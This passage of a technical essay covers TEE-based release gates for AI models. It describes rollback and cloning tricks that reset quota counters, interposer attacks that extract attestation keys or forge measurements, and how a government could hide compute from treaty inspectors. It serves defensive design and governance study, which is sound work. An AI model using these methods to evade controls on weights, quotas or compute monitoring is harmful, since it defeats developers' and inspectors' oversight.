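Zhou and colleagues object to the whole approach because a customer of an AI service can't switch on a TEE in the provider's data centre, or check an attestation report the provider doesn't offer. A TEE therefore protects customers only from providers willing to be checked, and those are probably not the ones to worry about most. Of the 50 defences Zhou and colleagues reviewed, ten use cryptography or hardware to protect customers from the provider, and all ten need the provider's cooperation.

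In NVIDIA's architecture, the objection has little force for the developer, because the bank wants the model and gets no key unless it supplies evidence. The bank has less leverage, since it may have to accept an image it hasn't read or go without the model.

Xie and colleagues reply that customers can make attestation a condition of doing business. Customers can then distinguish an operator that publishes a reproducible measurement from one that only asks for trust, and a company can forbid its staff to use any router that doesn't publish one. This works where customers have alternatives. There are many routers, but only a few companies offer the most capable models. AEGIS needs no help from the AI providers, so it protects traffic only until it reaches them, and they still read every prompt.

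Customers can also test a service from outside. Zhou and colleagues describe a method that compares a service's answers with those of a trusted copy of the model and detects many substitutions with about ten samples per prompt. It requires the original weights, which customers of a closed model don't have. More importantly, it can reveal that a provider is running the wrong model, but not that the provider is keeping or forwarding the prompts. Cryptographic methods can hide the prompts from the provider, but the provider has to agree to run them, and one of the few that researchers have run on a 7-billion-parameter model took about five minutes per token.

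So for egress, the objection holds against any provider that refuses to be checked. For example, a developer might run a release gate in a TEE on its own servers and announce that nobody gets more than 100 log-probability responses. Outsiders have no more evidence for that limit than if the gate were ordinary software, unless the developer lets them check the attestation reports and lets someone they trust read the code behind the measurements.

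## Keeping spent permissions spent: protection against state rollback

A release gate inside a confidential VM has to save its count on a disk that the operator controls. Even if the gate encrypts the count with a key that only it can use, the operator can copy the file today and put the copy back next month. The encryption only stops the operator from reading the file or changing a number in it.

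### Why an old file still passes

Suppose the gate saves its count in an encrypted file after each of the bank's 100 log-probability responses. When the bank has used all 100, one of its administrators shuts down the VM, restores a copy of the file saved when the count was 20, and restarts the VM. The gate decrypts the file, verifies its authentication tag, reads 20 and releases 80 more responses.

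The administrator can do this as often as they like. After r restores, the bank has received

100 + 80r

responses, so ten restores bring the total to 900. A copy made before the first response would yield 100 per restore instead of 80.

An old copy of the file still has a valid tag because the gate made that tag. An authentication tag proves that someone with the key wrote the file and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the file is the latest version. *It's a Feature, Not a Bug* (Burke, Vahldiek-Oberwagner and colleagues, 2025) calls such data "authentic yet stale". Attestation doesn't help either, because the measurement normally leaves out the count.

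*Rollback and Forking Detection for Trusted Execution Environments using Lightweight Collective Memory* (2017) points out that a TEE's protected memory loses its contents when the TEE stops. If the gate kept a hash of its latest file there, the administrator couldn't alter it, but the hash would be gone after a stop, when the gate needs it.

Administrators routinely restore backups for legitimate reasons, such as data corruption or a bad configuration change. Burke and colleagues object that existing defences treat every such restore as an attack, and their own system allows the restores that a policy authorises. For a release gate, it may be simpler to leave the count out of the backups, since restoring it, even legitimately, would give the bank 80 extra responses.

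### Two copies of the same gate

The bank can also cheat with a current file, by cloning the gate. Suppose the count stands at 60. The administrator starts a second VM from the same image and gives it a copy of the file. Both gates read 60 and each releases 40 more responses, so the bank receives 140 in total. A startup check for old files doesn't detect this, because both files were up to date when the gates read them.

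To prevent cloning, the developer has to limit the number of running copies or make them all draw on one shared record. *A Last-Level Defense for Application Integrity and Confidentiality* (Fernandez, Brito and colleagues, 2023) limits the copies with leases, which are temporary permissions to run. A copy without a lease can't run, even if its code and data are genuine.

### Counters that only go up

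The standard remedy for rollback is a monotonic counter, a number in protected hardware that software can raise but never lower. Each time the gate saves its file, it raises the counter and writes the new value into the file. After a restart, it compares the value in the file with the counter. If an old file contains 20 and the counter reads 100, the gate refuses to continue.

A badly timed crash can look like an attack. If the power fails after the gate raises the counter but before it saves the file, the file is one step behind the counter, just as it would be if someone had restored the previous version. The gate can't distinguish the two cases, so it should refuse, even though an honest operator then has to ask for help.

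The main drawbacks of hardware counters are slowness and wear. Intel's SGX, an older form of TEE that protects a single program, offered them on some processors. *CVM-Store* (Sommer, Misono and colleagues, 2026) reports that using them took 60 to 250 milliseconds and could wear them out within days. Confidential VMs have no such counter, so a developer who moves a gate from SGX to a newer confidential VM loses this protection.

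Many computers have a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small security chip with its own permanent memory. In *AMORT-V1*, Rishabh Das, Agendia and colleagues (2026) tested one with Raspberry Pi computers that number their reports, reserving 64 numbers at a time. (Rishabh Das is not the inventor of the Internet-Draft.) The researchers restored an old saved state in 150 trials. The version using an ordinary file reused 19,200 numbers, while the version with the TPM detected every old state and reused none. Each reservation with the TPM took 15.8 milliseconds.

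Another option is a replay-protected memory block, a small area in common types of flash storage with its own counter. *CRISP* (2024) found that this counter lasted much longer and responded faster than the other off-the-shelf counters in its comparison.

A cloud VM may have only a virtual TPM, a program that imitates the chip. The host can restore the virtual TPM's memory to an earlier state, including the record of failed password attempts. *SvTPM* (2019) moves that record into a hardware counter, which makes it much slower to update. A developer whose gate depends on a TPM should therefore check whether it is a real chip.

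A counter can also stop cloning. The system in *Trust Management as a Service* (2020) keeps a version number in its encrypted database and checks at startup that it equals the hardware counter. It then raises the counter before accepting any requests. A second copy of the database is now one step behind the counter, so a program that loads it exits. At an orderly shutdown, the system raises the version number to match. The counter changes only once per run, so its speed and wear hardly matter. But after a crash the numbers no longer match, and the system can't restart from that database. The design relies on another instance taking over, and the bank may not have one.

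All these counters require trust in the chip's maker. They also need a secure connection to the gate, because the operator controls everything between them. The counter should sign each reply and include a fresh number from the gate, or the operator could replay an old reading. The gate must also recognise its own counter, or the operator could connect a new one that starts at zero.

### Machines that remember the latest state

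The counter can be stored on separate machines from the gate. Suppose five machines each keep a copy of the count, and the gate treats a new count as saved once three of them have confirmed it. After a restart, the gate waits for three replies and uses the highest count. Any two groups of three out of five share at least one machine, so at least one reply contains the latest count. The system still works with two machines down.

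*Authenticated Key-Value Stores with Hardware Enclaves* (2019) describes ROTE, a 2017 design that builds a counter from TEEs on several remote machines. *CRISP* calls ROTE faster than the chips but too complex for wide adoption.

The protection depends on who runs the machines. If the machines hold the count only in memory, an operator who restarts three of the five at once can erase it. A bank that owned all five would be checking itself, so the developer should want other parties to own some of them.

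*Nimble* (Angel, Basu and colleagues, 2023) offers this kind of memory as a cloud service. Applications can add entries to its ledger, but nobody can remove them. The gate adds an entry for each new state, and after a restart it checks that its file matches the newest entry. A small program in a TEE protects the ledger, and ordinary cloud storage holds the data. Copies of the program on other machines keep the service available if a minority of them fail. Latency was 30 milliseconds with Microsoft's Azure Table storage.

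Customers of Nimble must trust the TEE's maker and the small program, but not the storage. The cloud company can still switch the service off, and a carefully designed gate then stops releasing anything.

### Keeping no state, or destroying the key

AEGIS and Apple's Private Cloud Compute avoid rollback by keeping no data between requests. A gate with a quota can't do this because it has to keep a count between requests, but it could keep that count for a single session and make everything from that session useless after a reboot.

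Xue, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Trusted Hardware Acceleration for Malicious-Secure Function Secret Sharing*, use this approach in a design for a protected module beside a GPU's cache, which also decides when results may leave. Function secret sharing splits a calculation between two servers so that neither sees the private input. The servers see an input x only as x + r, where r is a random number, or mask, that must never be used twice. If an operator rolls back the module and makes it hide x′ with the same mask, subtraction removes the mask:

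(x + r) − (x′ + r) = x − x′

The operator then knows the difference between two private inputs. Xue and colleagues argue that recording used masks in a file on the host gives no protection, because the host can restore an old copy. After a reboot, they allow the module to continue only if a trusted counter service confirms that its state is current, or if the module irrecoverably erases its master key and starts a new session with fresh attestation. The masks come from that key, so the module can't generate the old ones again after erasing it.

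Erasing the key requires no counter, but it loses any unfinished work and doesn't preserve a quota. If each new session begins with an allowance of 100 responses, the bank can get another 100 by rebooting, which is more than the 80 it gained from the old file. Somebody outside the module has to record what earlier sessions received. The developer might grant 10 responses per session and stop after ten sessions. The bank then needs the developer to be available after every restart, and the developer has to trust the module to erase the key properly.

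### Keyfort: counters, updates and migration

A gate also has to keep its count when the developer fixes a bug or the bank replaces a server. *On Securing the Software Development Lifecycle in IoT RISC-V Trusted Execution Environments* (Wilde, Briongos and colleagues, 2026) presents Keyfort, a toolkit that handles both cases for TEEs on RISC-V, an open processor design that car industry suppliers plan to adopt. A car presents a similar problem to the bank's server, because the car's owner physically possesses it and may want to bypass a paid subscription.

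In these TEEs, a small piece of firmware called the security monitor isolates protected programs from the operating system. Keyfort adds three records to the monitor:

- **Counters.** Each protected program can create counters and raise them. They belong to the program's name and not to one version of its code.
- **Versions.** The monitor remembers the latest installed version of each program. It refuses to start an older one, or a newer one that has not gone through the update procedure.
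- **Copies.** The monitor limits how many copies of a program can run at once. The default is one.

The first record solves a problem with updates. A TEE usually derives the key for saved files from the processor and the exact code, so a gate with a bug fix couldn't read the count its previous version saved. If the developer let the new version start from zero, every customer would get a new allowance. The second record would block the retired January image in the earlier example, even if the developer forgot to remove it from the approved list. Keyfort also puts the program's name, version and copy limit into the attestation report, so a remote party can check them.

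An update or a move to another device follows the same basic sequence:

1. The monitor sets up the new copy but doesn't let it run.
2. The old copy encrypts its state with a one-time key and stops accepting requests.
3. The monitor pauses the old copy and starts the new one, which loads the state.
4. The new copy confirms that it has the state, and the monitor destroys the old copy.
5. The new copy begins to accept requests.

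A move involves two monitors, and a message between them can get lost. In the worst case, neither copy runs and the old device raises an alarm. Wilde and colleagues considered a version that recovers automatically but rejected it because both copies might briefly run at the same time. That is the right choice for a quota, because delaying the customer is better than the risk that two active copies spend the same units twice.

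The one-time key prevents another form of rollback. *Migrating SGX Enclaves with Persistent State* (2018) describes how this rollback can happen when a program's data can move to a new machine but its counter can't. The new machine's counter starts from the beginning, so an old file with a low number can match it. With Keyfort, state exported during an earlier or failed move has a different key, so the new copy of the program can't open it.

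Keyfort adds about 750 lines of code: 160 for the counters, version checks and copy limits, 540 for updates and migration, and 50 for a trusted clock. Wilde and colleagues measured the delays on a small RISC-V board.

| Operation | State up to 16 KB | State of 1 MB |
|---|---|---|
| Update on the same device | 0.6 to 0.7 s, with under 10 ms out of service | 3.5 s, with 2.9 s out of service |
| Move to another device | 1.3 to 1.5 s, with under 0.7 s out of service | 4.5 s, with 3.7 s out of service |

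A gate that stores 16 bytes per customer could keep counts for about 1,000 customers in 16 KB. Using a counter slowed reads and writes by 0.88% to 1.63% for a 16-byte state and by less than 0.01% for a 1 MB state.

These figures depend on the monitor having somewhere safe to keep Keyfort's software counters when the power is off. Wilde and colleagues suggest the replay-protected memory block that many vehicles already have. They accept that without such memory, an attacker could roll back the monitor itself, so the protection would last only until the next restart. They don't give a separate time for writing to this memory, though the write could easily take longer than the rest of the operation. Keyfort lets many programs share one protected memory, but it can't replace that memory. Its users also have to trust the monitor, the processor and whoever has authority to order updates.

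### Reserving responses in blocks

A gate doesn't need a durable write for every response, and Das's draft explicitly permits batching. Suppose the gate reserves the bank's responses in blocks of ten. It first writes "10" to the protected record, then releases responses 1 to 10 while counting them in memory. The whole allowance then needs only ten writes.

| Event | Protected record | Responses released | Units wasted |
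|---|---|---|---|
| The gate reserves 1 to 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| It releases 1 to 3 | 10 | 3 | 0 |
| The power fails and the gate restarts | 10 | 3 | 7 |
| The gate reserves 11 to 20 | 20 | 3 | 7 |
| It releases 11 to 20 | 20 | 13 | 7 |

After the restart, the gate cannot determine how many units of the first block it used, so it treats all ten as spent. A crash can waste at most ten units, if it comes just after a reservation. A crash can never add units, because the number of responses released never exceeds the protected record, and the record never exceeds 100.

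The gate must record responses before it releases them. CVM-Store, Sommer and colleagues' storage system, also groups its updates, but it confirms each group with an outside counter afterwards. A crash can therefore take the data back to the last confirmed group, or lose up to two groups in the faster of its two modes. That may be acceptable for ordinary files, but if a gate released ten responses before recording them, the bank could cut the power after the tenth, restart and receive ten more, as often as it liked.

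Batching makes even slow counters practical.

| Where the gate records the count | One durable write | Average per response in blocks of ten |
|---|---|---|
| SGX counter, as reported by Sommer and colleagues | 60 to 250 ms | 6 to 25 ms |
| Nimble on Azure Table | 30 ms | 3 ms |
| TPM, as measured by Das, Agendia and colleagues | 15.8 ms | 1.6 ms |

It also reduces wear. If the memory survives W writes, each write covers R responses and the service releases q responses per second, the memory lasts

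W × R / q seconds.

Das, Agendia and colleagues assume a limit of 500,000 counter writes. A gate that releases ten privileged responses per second in blocks of ten would use those up in under six days, while blocks of 1,000 would make them last about 19 months. Blocks of 1,000 are too large for a customer with an allowance of 100, but the gate can instead save many customers' small reservations in one file and protect the file with a single counter update.

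An attacker who can crash the gate repeatedly can still waste a customer's allowance. Ten crashes, each just after a reservation, would use up all 100 units without releasing anything. If the bank did this, it would waste only its own allowance, but on a shared service an attacker could waste someone else's.

### Several accelerators, one allowance

The same method works when several accelerators serve one customer. With four accelerators, a central record assigns units 1 to 10 to the first, 11 to 20 to the second, and so on, and then stands at 40. Each accelerator can release its ten responses without contacting the others, and no two can use the same unit.

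If the second accelerator crashes after four responses, it loses the other six and requests a new block, 41 to 50. If all four crash at once, the customer loses at most 40 units. Smaller blocks would waste fewer units but require more frequent contact with the central record.

An accelerator must not save its block to disk and reload it after a restart, because the operator could then restore the file and spend the same ten units again. It should keep the block only in protected memory, so that the block is lost when the power goes off. For the same reason, an accelerator must delete its copy of any unused units before returning them.

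This arrangement also protects against cloning, as long as the central record gives every running copy its own block. A cloned gate that requests units receives new numbers, which count towards the same 100. The central record still needs one of the protections against rollback, but the accelerators don't each need a permanent counter.

### Which tiers can claim it

Moving a gate to a higher tier doesn't by itself protect its count from rollback. The gate also needs a source of freshness, something outside the attacker's control that records the latest state, and Das's Python program has none.

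A hardened gateway that uses a TPM or a service such as Nimble should resist someone who can restore its disk but can't change its software, such as an employee who manages only the backups. It can't be relied on to resist its own administrator, who can remove the rollback check from the code.

A confidential VM without an outside counter is weaker against rollback than a gateway with a TPM. With access to a counter, the VM can provide stronger assurance than the gateway, because the measurement covers the code that checks the counter, so the host's administrator can't remove the check without losing the key. The developer still has to make sure that the bank doesn't control the counter.

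Accelerator firmware and dedicated silicon could keep the count in protected permanent memory on the device, so they would not need an outside service. A chip without such memory has the same problem as the confidential VM. Xue and colleagues' module is part of the GPU chip, yet after a reboot it needs a trusted counter service or a new key. Firmware also has to resist downgrades, since an older version might not check the counter.

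## Physical attacks on confidential computing in 2025 and 2026

Counters and shared records protect only the gate's saved file. While the gate is running, its count and the key that decrypts the weights are in the server's memory. A confidential VM encrypts that memory, but in 2025 and 2026 academic researchers published four ways to bypass the encryption with equipment costing about $50 to $1,000.

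All four use an interposer, a small circuit board that fits between a memory module and its slot on the motherboard. Everything the processor reads from or writes to that module then passes through the attacker's board.

### The four attacks

| Attack | Processors and memory | Equipment | What the researchers obtained | Effect on GPU attestation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap (2025) | Intel SGX, DDR4 | Under $1,000 | An attestation key | None reported |
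| Battering RAM (2025) | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP, DDR4 | About $50 | Read and write access to SGX memory; replay of encrypted memory | None reported |
| TEE.fail (2025) | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, DDR5 | Under $1,000 | An Intel attestation key; signing keys from an AMD confidential VM | Passed NVIDIA's check with no protection running |
| DDRop (2026) | Intel TDX and SGX, AMD SEV-SNP, DDR5 | $159 | Control of a TDX VM's memory; a forged measurement | None reported |

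DDR4 and DDR5 are successive generations of memory, and current cloud servers use DDR5.

WireTap and TEE.fail, both from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, only record encrypted memory traffic. The WireTap team extracted a key from a machine "in fully trusted status" (quoted in The Hacker News, 2025) in 45 minutes or less, according to SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion*. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, built theirs for under $1,000 from second-hand parts, using tweezers and simple soldering irons. AMD's newest chips hide a confidential VM's encrypted memory from the hypervisor, but not from someone recording traffic on the memory bus.

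Battering RAM and DDRop change what the processor reads back. KU Leuven, whose researchers worked on both attacks, says Battering RAM's hardware costs less than 50 euros. SecurityWeek reported that Battering RAM followed BadRAM, a 2024 attack by the same team that needed $10 of equipment. According to TU Graz's *Past the Perimeter* (2026), the chipmakers responded to BadRAM with firmware defences, which Battering RAM then defeated.

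DDR5's redesigned commands block the method used in Battering RAM, so DDRop makes the memory discard selected writes instead. De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) put the cost of parts at $159 in *DDRop*, excluding labour and research, and have published the designs.

Both attacks require control of privileged software as well as physical access. Schneier (2025) points out in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that TEE.fail requires control of the operating system's kernel. DDRop requires control of the hypervisor and startup firmware. But TEEs are supposed to withstand an attacker with that kind of control. DDRop's board takes minutes to install, and the attacker does everything else in software. In the earlier example, the bank's IT staff already have both kinds of access, because they have the administrator's password and the key to the server room.

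### Why memory encryption fails on the wires

Server processors encrypt memory in a way that depends on three things:

stored data = E(key, address, content)

If a program writes the same content to the same address twice, the stored data is identical both times. Someone watching the wires can recognise the repetition and work out some of the content by comparing the data with known values. WireTap and TEE.fail depend on this.

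The formula also contains nothing that changes with time, so old stored data still decrypts correctly, and the processor can't detect whether it is reading the latest value. Battering RAM and DDRop exploit this lack of freshness.

Intel's older SGX for personal computers didn't have this weakness, because its encryption also changed with every write:

stored data = E(key, address, version, content)

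Chuang and colleagues explain that Intel gave this up to increase the memory it could encrypt from 512 MB to 1 TB. One terabyte contains about 16 billion blocks of 64 bytes. A processor that gave each block a version number would have to store the numbers and protect them from rollback too, which would take space and slow every access.

Without freshness protection, an attacker could roll back memory in a running machine, which weakens the scheme of reserving responses in blocks. Suppose the gate has reserved responses 1 to 10 and is counting them in memory. If an attacker could keep discarding the update from 3 to 4, the gate would go on releasing response 4 indefinitely. The hardware counter wouldn't reveal this because the gate checks it only when starting a new block or after a restart. De Meulemeester and colleagues don't report an attack on a quota, and a frequently updated counter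 might stay inside the processor, where the interposer can't reach it.

### Reading one machine

An attacker who can read a server's memory can take the data it protects. De Meulemeester and colleagues attacked TDX in its default mode. They switched a victim's VM into debug mode, copied its memory in plaintext, and then restored the original data so that the VM showed no sign of tampering. Each attempt had a 50% chance of working.

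If one of the bank's administrators did this while the model was loading, they could find the key that decrypts the weights. They wouldn't need to copy terabytes from memory because the bank already has the encrypted file. Running the model on a GPU doesn't remove the risk. The attacks target the main processor's memory rather than the GPU's, but NVIDIA's key-release sequence sends the key to the confidential VM, which runs on the main processor.

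In principle, the damage is limited to the attacked machine. But every server running a model holds the same weights, so an attack on one can expose them. Shared keys also spread the damage. Secret, a blockchain network, gave all its validators (the computers that run the network) the same master key, and Chuang and colleagues obtained it by attacking one of them. Similarly, if a developer's release gates all share one signing key, anyone who extracts it from one server can issue permissions for all the others.

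### Forging attestation for other machines

Extracting an attestation key has much wider consequences. Attestation for both SGX and TDX depends on a key specific to one processor and certified by Intel. With such a key, Chuang and colleagues could sign any report they liked on computers with no protection running. Keysight (2025), a maker of test equipment, describes reports forged with the key extracted in the WireTap attack as indistinguishable from valid ones.

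An attacker could therefore buy a server, extract its key at home and send the developer's key broker a forged report. The signature is valid, the measurement matches and the random number is fresh, so the broker sends the weight key to an ordinary computer. The attacker still needs the encrypted file and an identity that the broker accepts, but an employee of the bank might have both, and would not need to touch the bank's servers. One stolen key threatens any developer whose broker accepts every genuine Intel processor.

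TEE.fail also affects GPUs. Software inside the confidential VM is supposed to verify that the GPU belongs to the same machine, but an attacker who forges a processor report can replace that software. Chuang and colleagues presented an NVIDIA attestation from another computer as their own, then ran AI workloads without any TEE protection. They didn't need to break NVIDIA's cryptography because the attestation was genuine.

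DDRop forges attestation without extracting a key. The attacker starts a VM containing a backdoor and overwrites its measurement with a trusted VM's measurement. The processor then signs the false measurement. This works only on the machine with the interposer, whereas someone with a stolen key can sign reports anywhere.

### The vendors' reply

After WireTap and Battering RAM, Intel replied that such attacks are outside the scope of its memory encryption, which gives limited confidentiality against physical attackers and no protection against replay, as Intel had stated in a 2021 paper. Intel therefore didn't plan to issue a CVE, the standard public identifier for a security flaw. It kept that position in *TEE.fail* (2025). AMD also considers physical attacks out of scope and plans no mitigations, according to its *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition*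 (2025). SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* reports that both companies gave the same answer to DDRop. The TEE.fail team also informed NVIDIA, which acknowledged the issue and was preparing a statement, according to Cybersecurity Help's *TEE.Fail attack exposes secrets in Intel and AMD secure enclaves*.

The reply is reasonable for a developer that runs its model in its own guarded building, or in a cloud company's data centre that it trusts to keep intruders away from the hardware. The TEE then protects against a remote attacker who has stolen an administrator's password. But guards can't stop an attacker from extracting a key from a machine elsewhere, so the key broker also has to check that a report comes from a machine inside the guarded building. The vendors' short statements leave this check largely to the customer.

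The reply fails when the weights go to a site the developer doesn't control. Chuang and colleagues point out that server TEEs rely on the operator for physical security, while many customers use them because they don't want to trust the operator. In the bank example, the confidential VM would still help against outsiders who broke into the bank's network, but the developer wanted protection from the bank.

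Even a good data centre doesn't fully protect the hardware. De Meulemeester and colleagues list dishonest technicians, tampering during delivery and access compelled by law enforcement as ways to reach it.

The reply also does not cover attacks that need no physical access, which remain a risk even in a guarded building where a developer could perhaps ignore interposers. Researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed one in April 2026, which Tom's Hardware described in *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*. It let a malicious cloud host read a confidential VM's memory and forge its attestation, with a 100% success rate on AMD's Zen 5 chips. AMD accepted this as a flaw, gave it a CVE and issued firmware updates. XCA's *Mior* (2026) reaches a similar result by another software route, and *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes how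 software alone can extract the root seed of the attestation keys on AMD's EPYC Milan processors.

### MIRI's analysis: TEEs under a treaty

An international agreement on AI is a harder case than the bank, because the suspected cheat may be a government that owns the data centre. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) examines whether TEEs could still help inspectors. It was written during a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI, and doesn't necessarily represent the institute's view.

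The argument for TEEs is that companies already want them. Apple, Google and others use them to convince customers that nobody can read their prompts. An inspector could use the same attestation to confirm that a server runs approved software with the required safety checks, without reading any prompts. Gloria Z hopes commercial demand will pay for much of what a treaty would need.

But the party under inspection has physical access to the chips, so the inspector needs protection from the very attacks that the vendors exclude. Gloria Z calls key extraction with an interposer "relatively low-hanging fruit" in this setting. The inspector also has to trust the chipmaker, because anyone who can certify attestation keys can produce valid reports for chips that don't exist, and a government might pressure a chipmaker in its own country. Countries are therefore unlikely to accept a system that relies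 only on vendors from one of them.

A third problem would remain even if the hardware were perfect. Attestation describes one VM, and the operator can start another beside it that the inspector never hears about. Gloria Z considers a data centre with 10,000 GPUs, each performing 10^15 operations per second, whose operator hides 1% of the capacity:

10,000 × 10^15 × 0.01 = 10^17 operations per second

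At that rate the operator would reach 10^24 operations, the strict threshold in MIRI's proposed treaty, in roughly 100 days.

Gloria Z sorts the problems by how hard they are to solve. Physical and software attacks are among the easiest, since engineers can keep finding and fixing the worst flaws. Open chip designs and reproducible software need more money and willingness. Nobody yet has a settled way to account for hidden computing or to avoid trusting the vendor's keys. Gloria Z concludes that the security issues are "numerous and fixable", and that the largest is the difficulty of auditing hardware.

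That seems right for software flaws but optimistic about memory encryption, since no update can repair chips already in data centres. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, proposes a lower standard for treaties, under which hardware must reveal tampering so that inspectors can respond, but need not prevent it. This standard is less useful to developers, who can't recover stolen weights.

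### Listing the machines that may receive a key

Guards, cameras and locked racks are the most direct defence, but they have to cover a server's whole life, because an attacker who fits an interposer during delivery doesn't need to return. Inspecting machines on arrival would help. Checking for unusually slow memory is less reliable, because DDRop's interposer runs at full speed, unlike earlier DDR5 interposers, which slowed the memory.

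The developer must also know that a report comes from a guarded machine. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) proposes a simple check based on the unique number in each processor. An organisation records the numbers of the machines it manages and signs a certificate for each. After the usual attestation checks, the verifier compares the number in the evidence with the certificate. A report signed with a stolen key fails because the vendor's certificate ties the key to the processor it came from, which the organisation hasn't certified. The check adds about five milliseconds.

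Sakurai compares the design with several others:

| Scheme | Who vouches for the machine | Main drawback, according to Sakurai |
|---|---|---|
| AMD's VLEK | A cloud company registered with AMD | Only for cloud companies and AMD chips |
| Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements | The machine's owner | Only for Intel chips |
| Data Center Execution Assurance | A cloud company, through a TPM | Also relies on the TPM, which takes 300 to 550 ms |
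| Proof of Cloud | Several organisations, by majority vote | Costly registration, which can include witnesses on site |
| TEE Anchor | Any organisation | Relies on that organisation's physical security |

The last drawback applies in some form to all five. If the bank signs the certificates, the developer learns only that the server is in the bank's building, which it already knew. The developer would do better to keep its own list of servers that it has inspected and sealed. This would block forged reports from servers outside the list, but a DDRop attacker at a listed server could still present a false measurement with the right processor number. The server would also need a tamper-resistant enclosure to rule that out.

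A list also helps with a flaw in how clients connect to TEEs. Researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden showed that an attacker can divert a connection from a genuine server to a compromised one, because attestation identifies the software but not its location. They tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented the attack, according to SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026). Sakurai argues that diversion does little harm if every machine the client accepts is well guarded, but this argument assumes that the software on those machines has no exploitable bugs.

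### Revoking stolen keys

Once a processor's key is known to be stolen, the vendor can revoke its certificate, and verifiers that check the revocation list will reject the processor's reports. Sakurai notes that revocation can take time, so TEE Anchor lets an organisation withdraw its own certificate immediately.

A stolen key is hard to detect because an attacker who extracts one from a privately bought server has no reason to tell anyone, and reports signed with it look normal. A broker might notice key requests from the same processor in two places at once, but a careful attacker needs only one successful request. Revocation then prevents further key releases but doesn't protect weights the attacker has already decrypted. A short list of approved machines therefore protects much better against this threat than a long list of banned ones.

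### Changing the encryption

Intel offers a partial improvement, a "cryptographic integrity" mode on its fifth-generation Xeon and some Xeon 6 processors, and recommends it against attacks like Battering RAM. Against DDRop, the mode prevents an attacker from tampering with other customers' VMs, but De Meulemeester and colleagues found that attackers can still forge the measurement of a VM they started themselves. The mode therefore gives some protection to a machine's contents, but a false report could still trigger the release of keys.

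A full repair would make the encryption vary with every write and let the processor detect when memory returns old data. The older SGX did both, but the repair would have to cover a terabyte or more of memory, which Chuang and colleagues say needs further research. Intel has indicated that it can't change the encryption engine in current chips through a microcode update, so the repair requires new processors, and servers bought today will keep the weakness for as long as they run. Until repaired processors are in use, a developer that sends weights to a site it doesn't control should assume that a determined host can read them, and should keep its most valuable models on sites it controls.

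## Accelerator firmware: signed, measured and protected against downgrade

The interposer attacks targeted the memory of a server's main processor, but large models do most of their computing on accelerators, which have their own memory and firmware. *GUARDAIN*, by Dhar, Thorens and colleagues, describes the firmware of one such chip, Huawei's Ascend 910A. The firmware starts the chip, manages the connection to the host computer, controls which parts of the chip's memory the host can reach, and distributes tasks to the cores that do the arithmetic.

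A release gate in this firmware would be very close to the data, because the model computes the scores behind log-probabilities in the accelerator's memory. A gate on the host can act only after the driver, the software that operates the accelerator, has copied those scores out, and a compromised driver can send the copy elsewhere. Firmware could keep the scores on the chip until it had checked a permission. This would work only if the developer knew which firmware the chip was running and the firmware controlled every path by which data could leave the chip. Chipmakers have good methods for identifying firmware but have done much less to make it control those paths.

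### What happens at power-on

CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* specifies an open root of trust, the part of a chip on which all later security checks depend. Chipmakers build it into a larger chip, such as a GPU, a server processor or a network card, and it takes up about a quarter of a square millimetre. The Open Compute Project (2025), an industry group that shares data-centre designs, released version 2.0 with contributions from AMD, Microsoft and Nvidia. The group says Google and Microsoft have committed to using Caliptra in their own cloud chips and AMD in its server chips, but it lists no Nvidia GPU.

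When the chip powers on, Caliptra works through these steps:

1. **Fixed boot code.** Caliptra runs code that the factory built into the circuits. An attacker can't replace this code, though the vendor can't repair it either.
2. **Device identity.** The hardware decrypts a secret unique to this chip, derives keys from it and erases the decrypted copy. Software can use the keys but can't read them.
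3. **Signature check.** The boot code confirms that the vendor signed the next piece of firmware. The machine's owner can require its own signature as well.
4. **Version check.** The boot code rejects firmware older than a minimum recorded in fuses, tiny links in the chip that change permanently once somebody burns them.
5. **Measurement.** Caliptra hashes the firmware and derives a new signing key that depends on the hash. Altered firmware gets a different key, so it can't sign reports as the approved version.

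Secure boot blocks unapproved firmware, and measured boot records which firmware ran. Caliptra does both for its own firmware, but its role for the rest of the chip depends on how the chipmaker installs it. In passive mode, it only stores the measurements that other boot code sends it. In subsystem mode, it must also approve the other firmware before it runs. Someone buying an accelerator with Caliptra therefore needs to know which mode it uses.

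The design also offers some protection against stolen identity keys. An owner can burn up to two random values into a new chip, which changes the keys derived from then on. A thief who copied the factory secret during delivery can't calculate the new keys. But the owner has to register the chip carefully on arrival, because a thief with the factory secret could try to register a fake one then.

### Refusing version 4

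Suppose version 4 of the firmware has a flaw that lets the host read protected memory, and version 5 fixes it. The vendor signed both, so a signature check alone would accept either. Caliptra's rule is stricter:

start the firmware only if its signature is valid and its security version ≥ the minimum in the fuses

The security version is part of the signed header, so an attacker can't relabel version 4 as version 5 without invalidating the signature.

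| Stage | Minimum in the fuses | Version 4 | Version 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vendor has just released version 5 | 4 | Starts | Starts |
| The owner has installed version 5 but left the fuses alone | 4 | Starts | Starts |
| The owner has raised the minimum | 5 | Device refuses it | Starts |

Installing the fix therefore doesn't block the downgrade, because an attacker can bring back version 4 until the owner raises the minimum version. Owners have a good reason to wait, since they can't lower the minimum again if version 5 turns out to crash their servers. CHIPS Alliance calls the ability to return to an earlier version critical for the largest cloud companies.

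The fuses need to support only 64 steps, so vendors have to save the steps for serious flaws. At four steps a year, they would last 16 years. A vendor that handles downgrades another way can permanently disable the check. Caliptra includes that setting in its measurements, so a remote verifier can tell whether the check is disabled.

These fuse rules cover Caliptra's own firmware. The accelerator's maker has to apply an equivalent rule to the firmware that schedules tasks and moves data, or an attacker could still downgrade that firmware.

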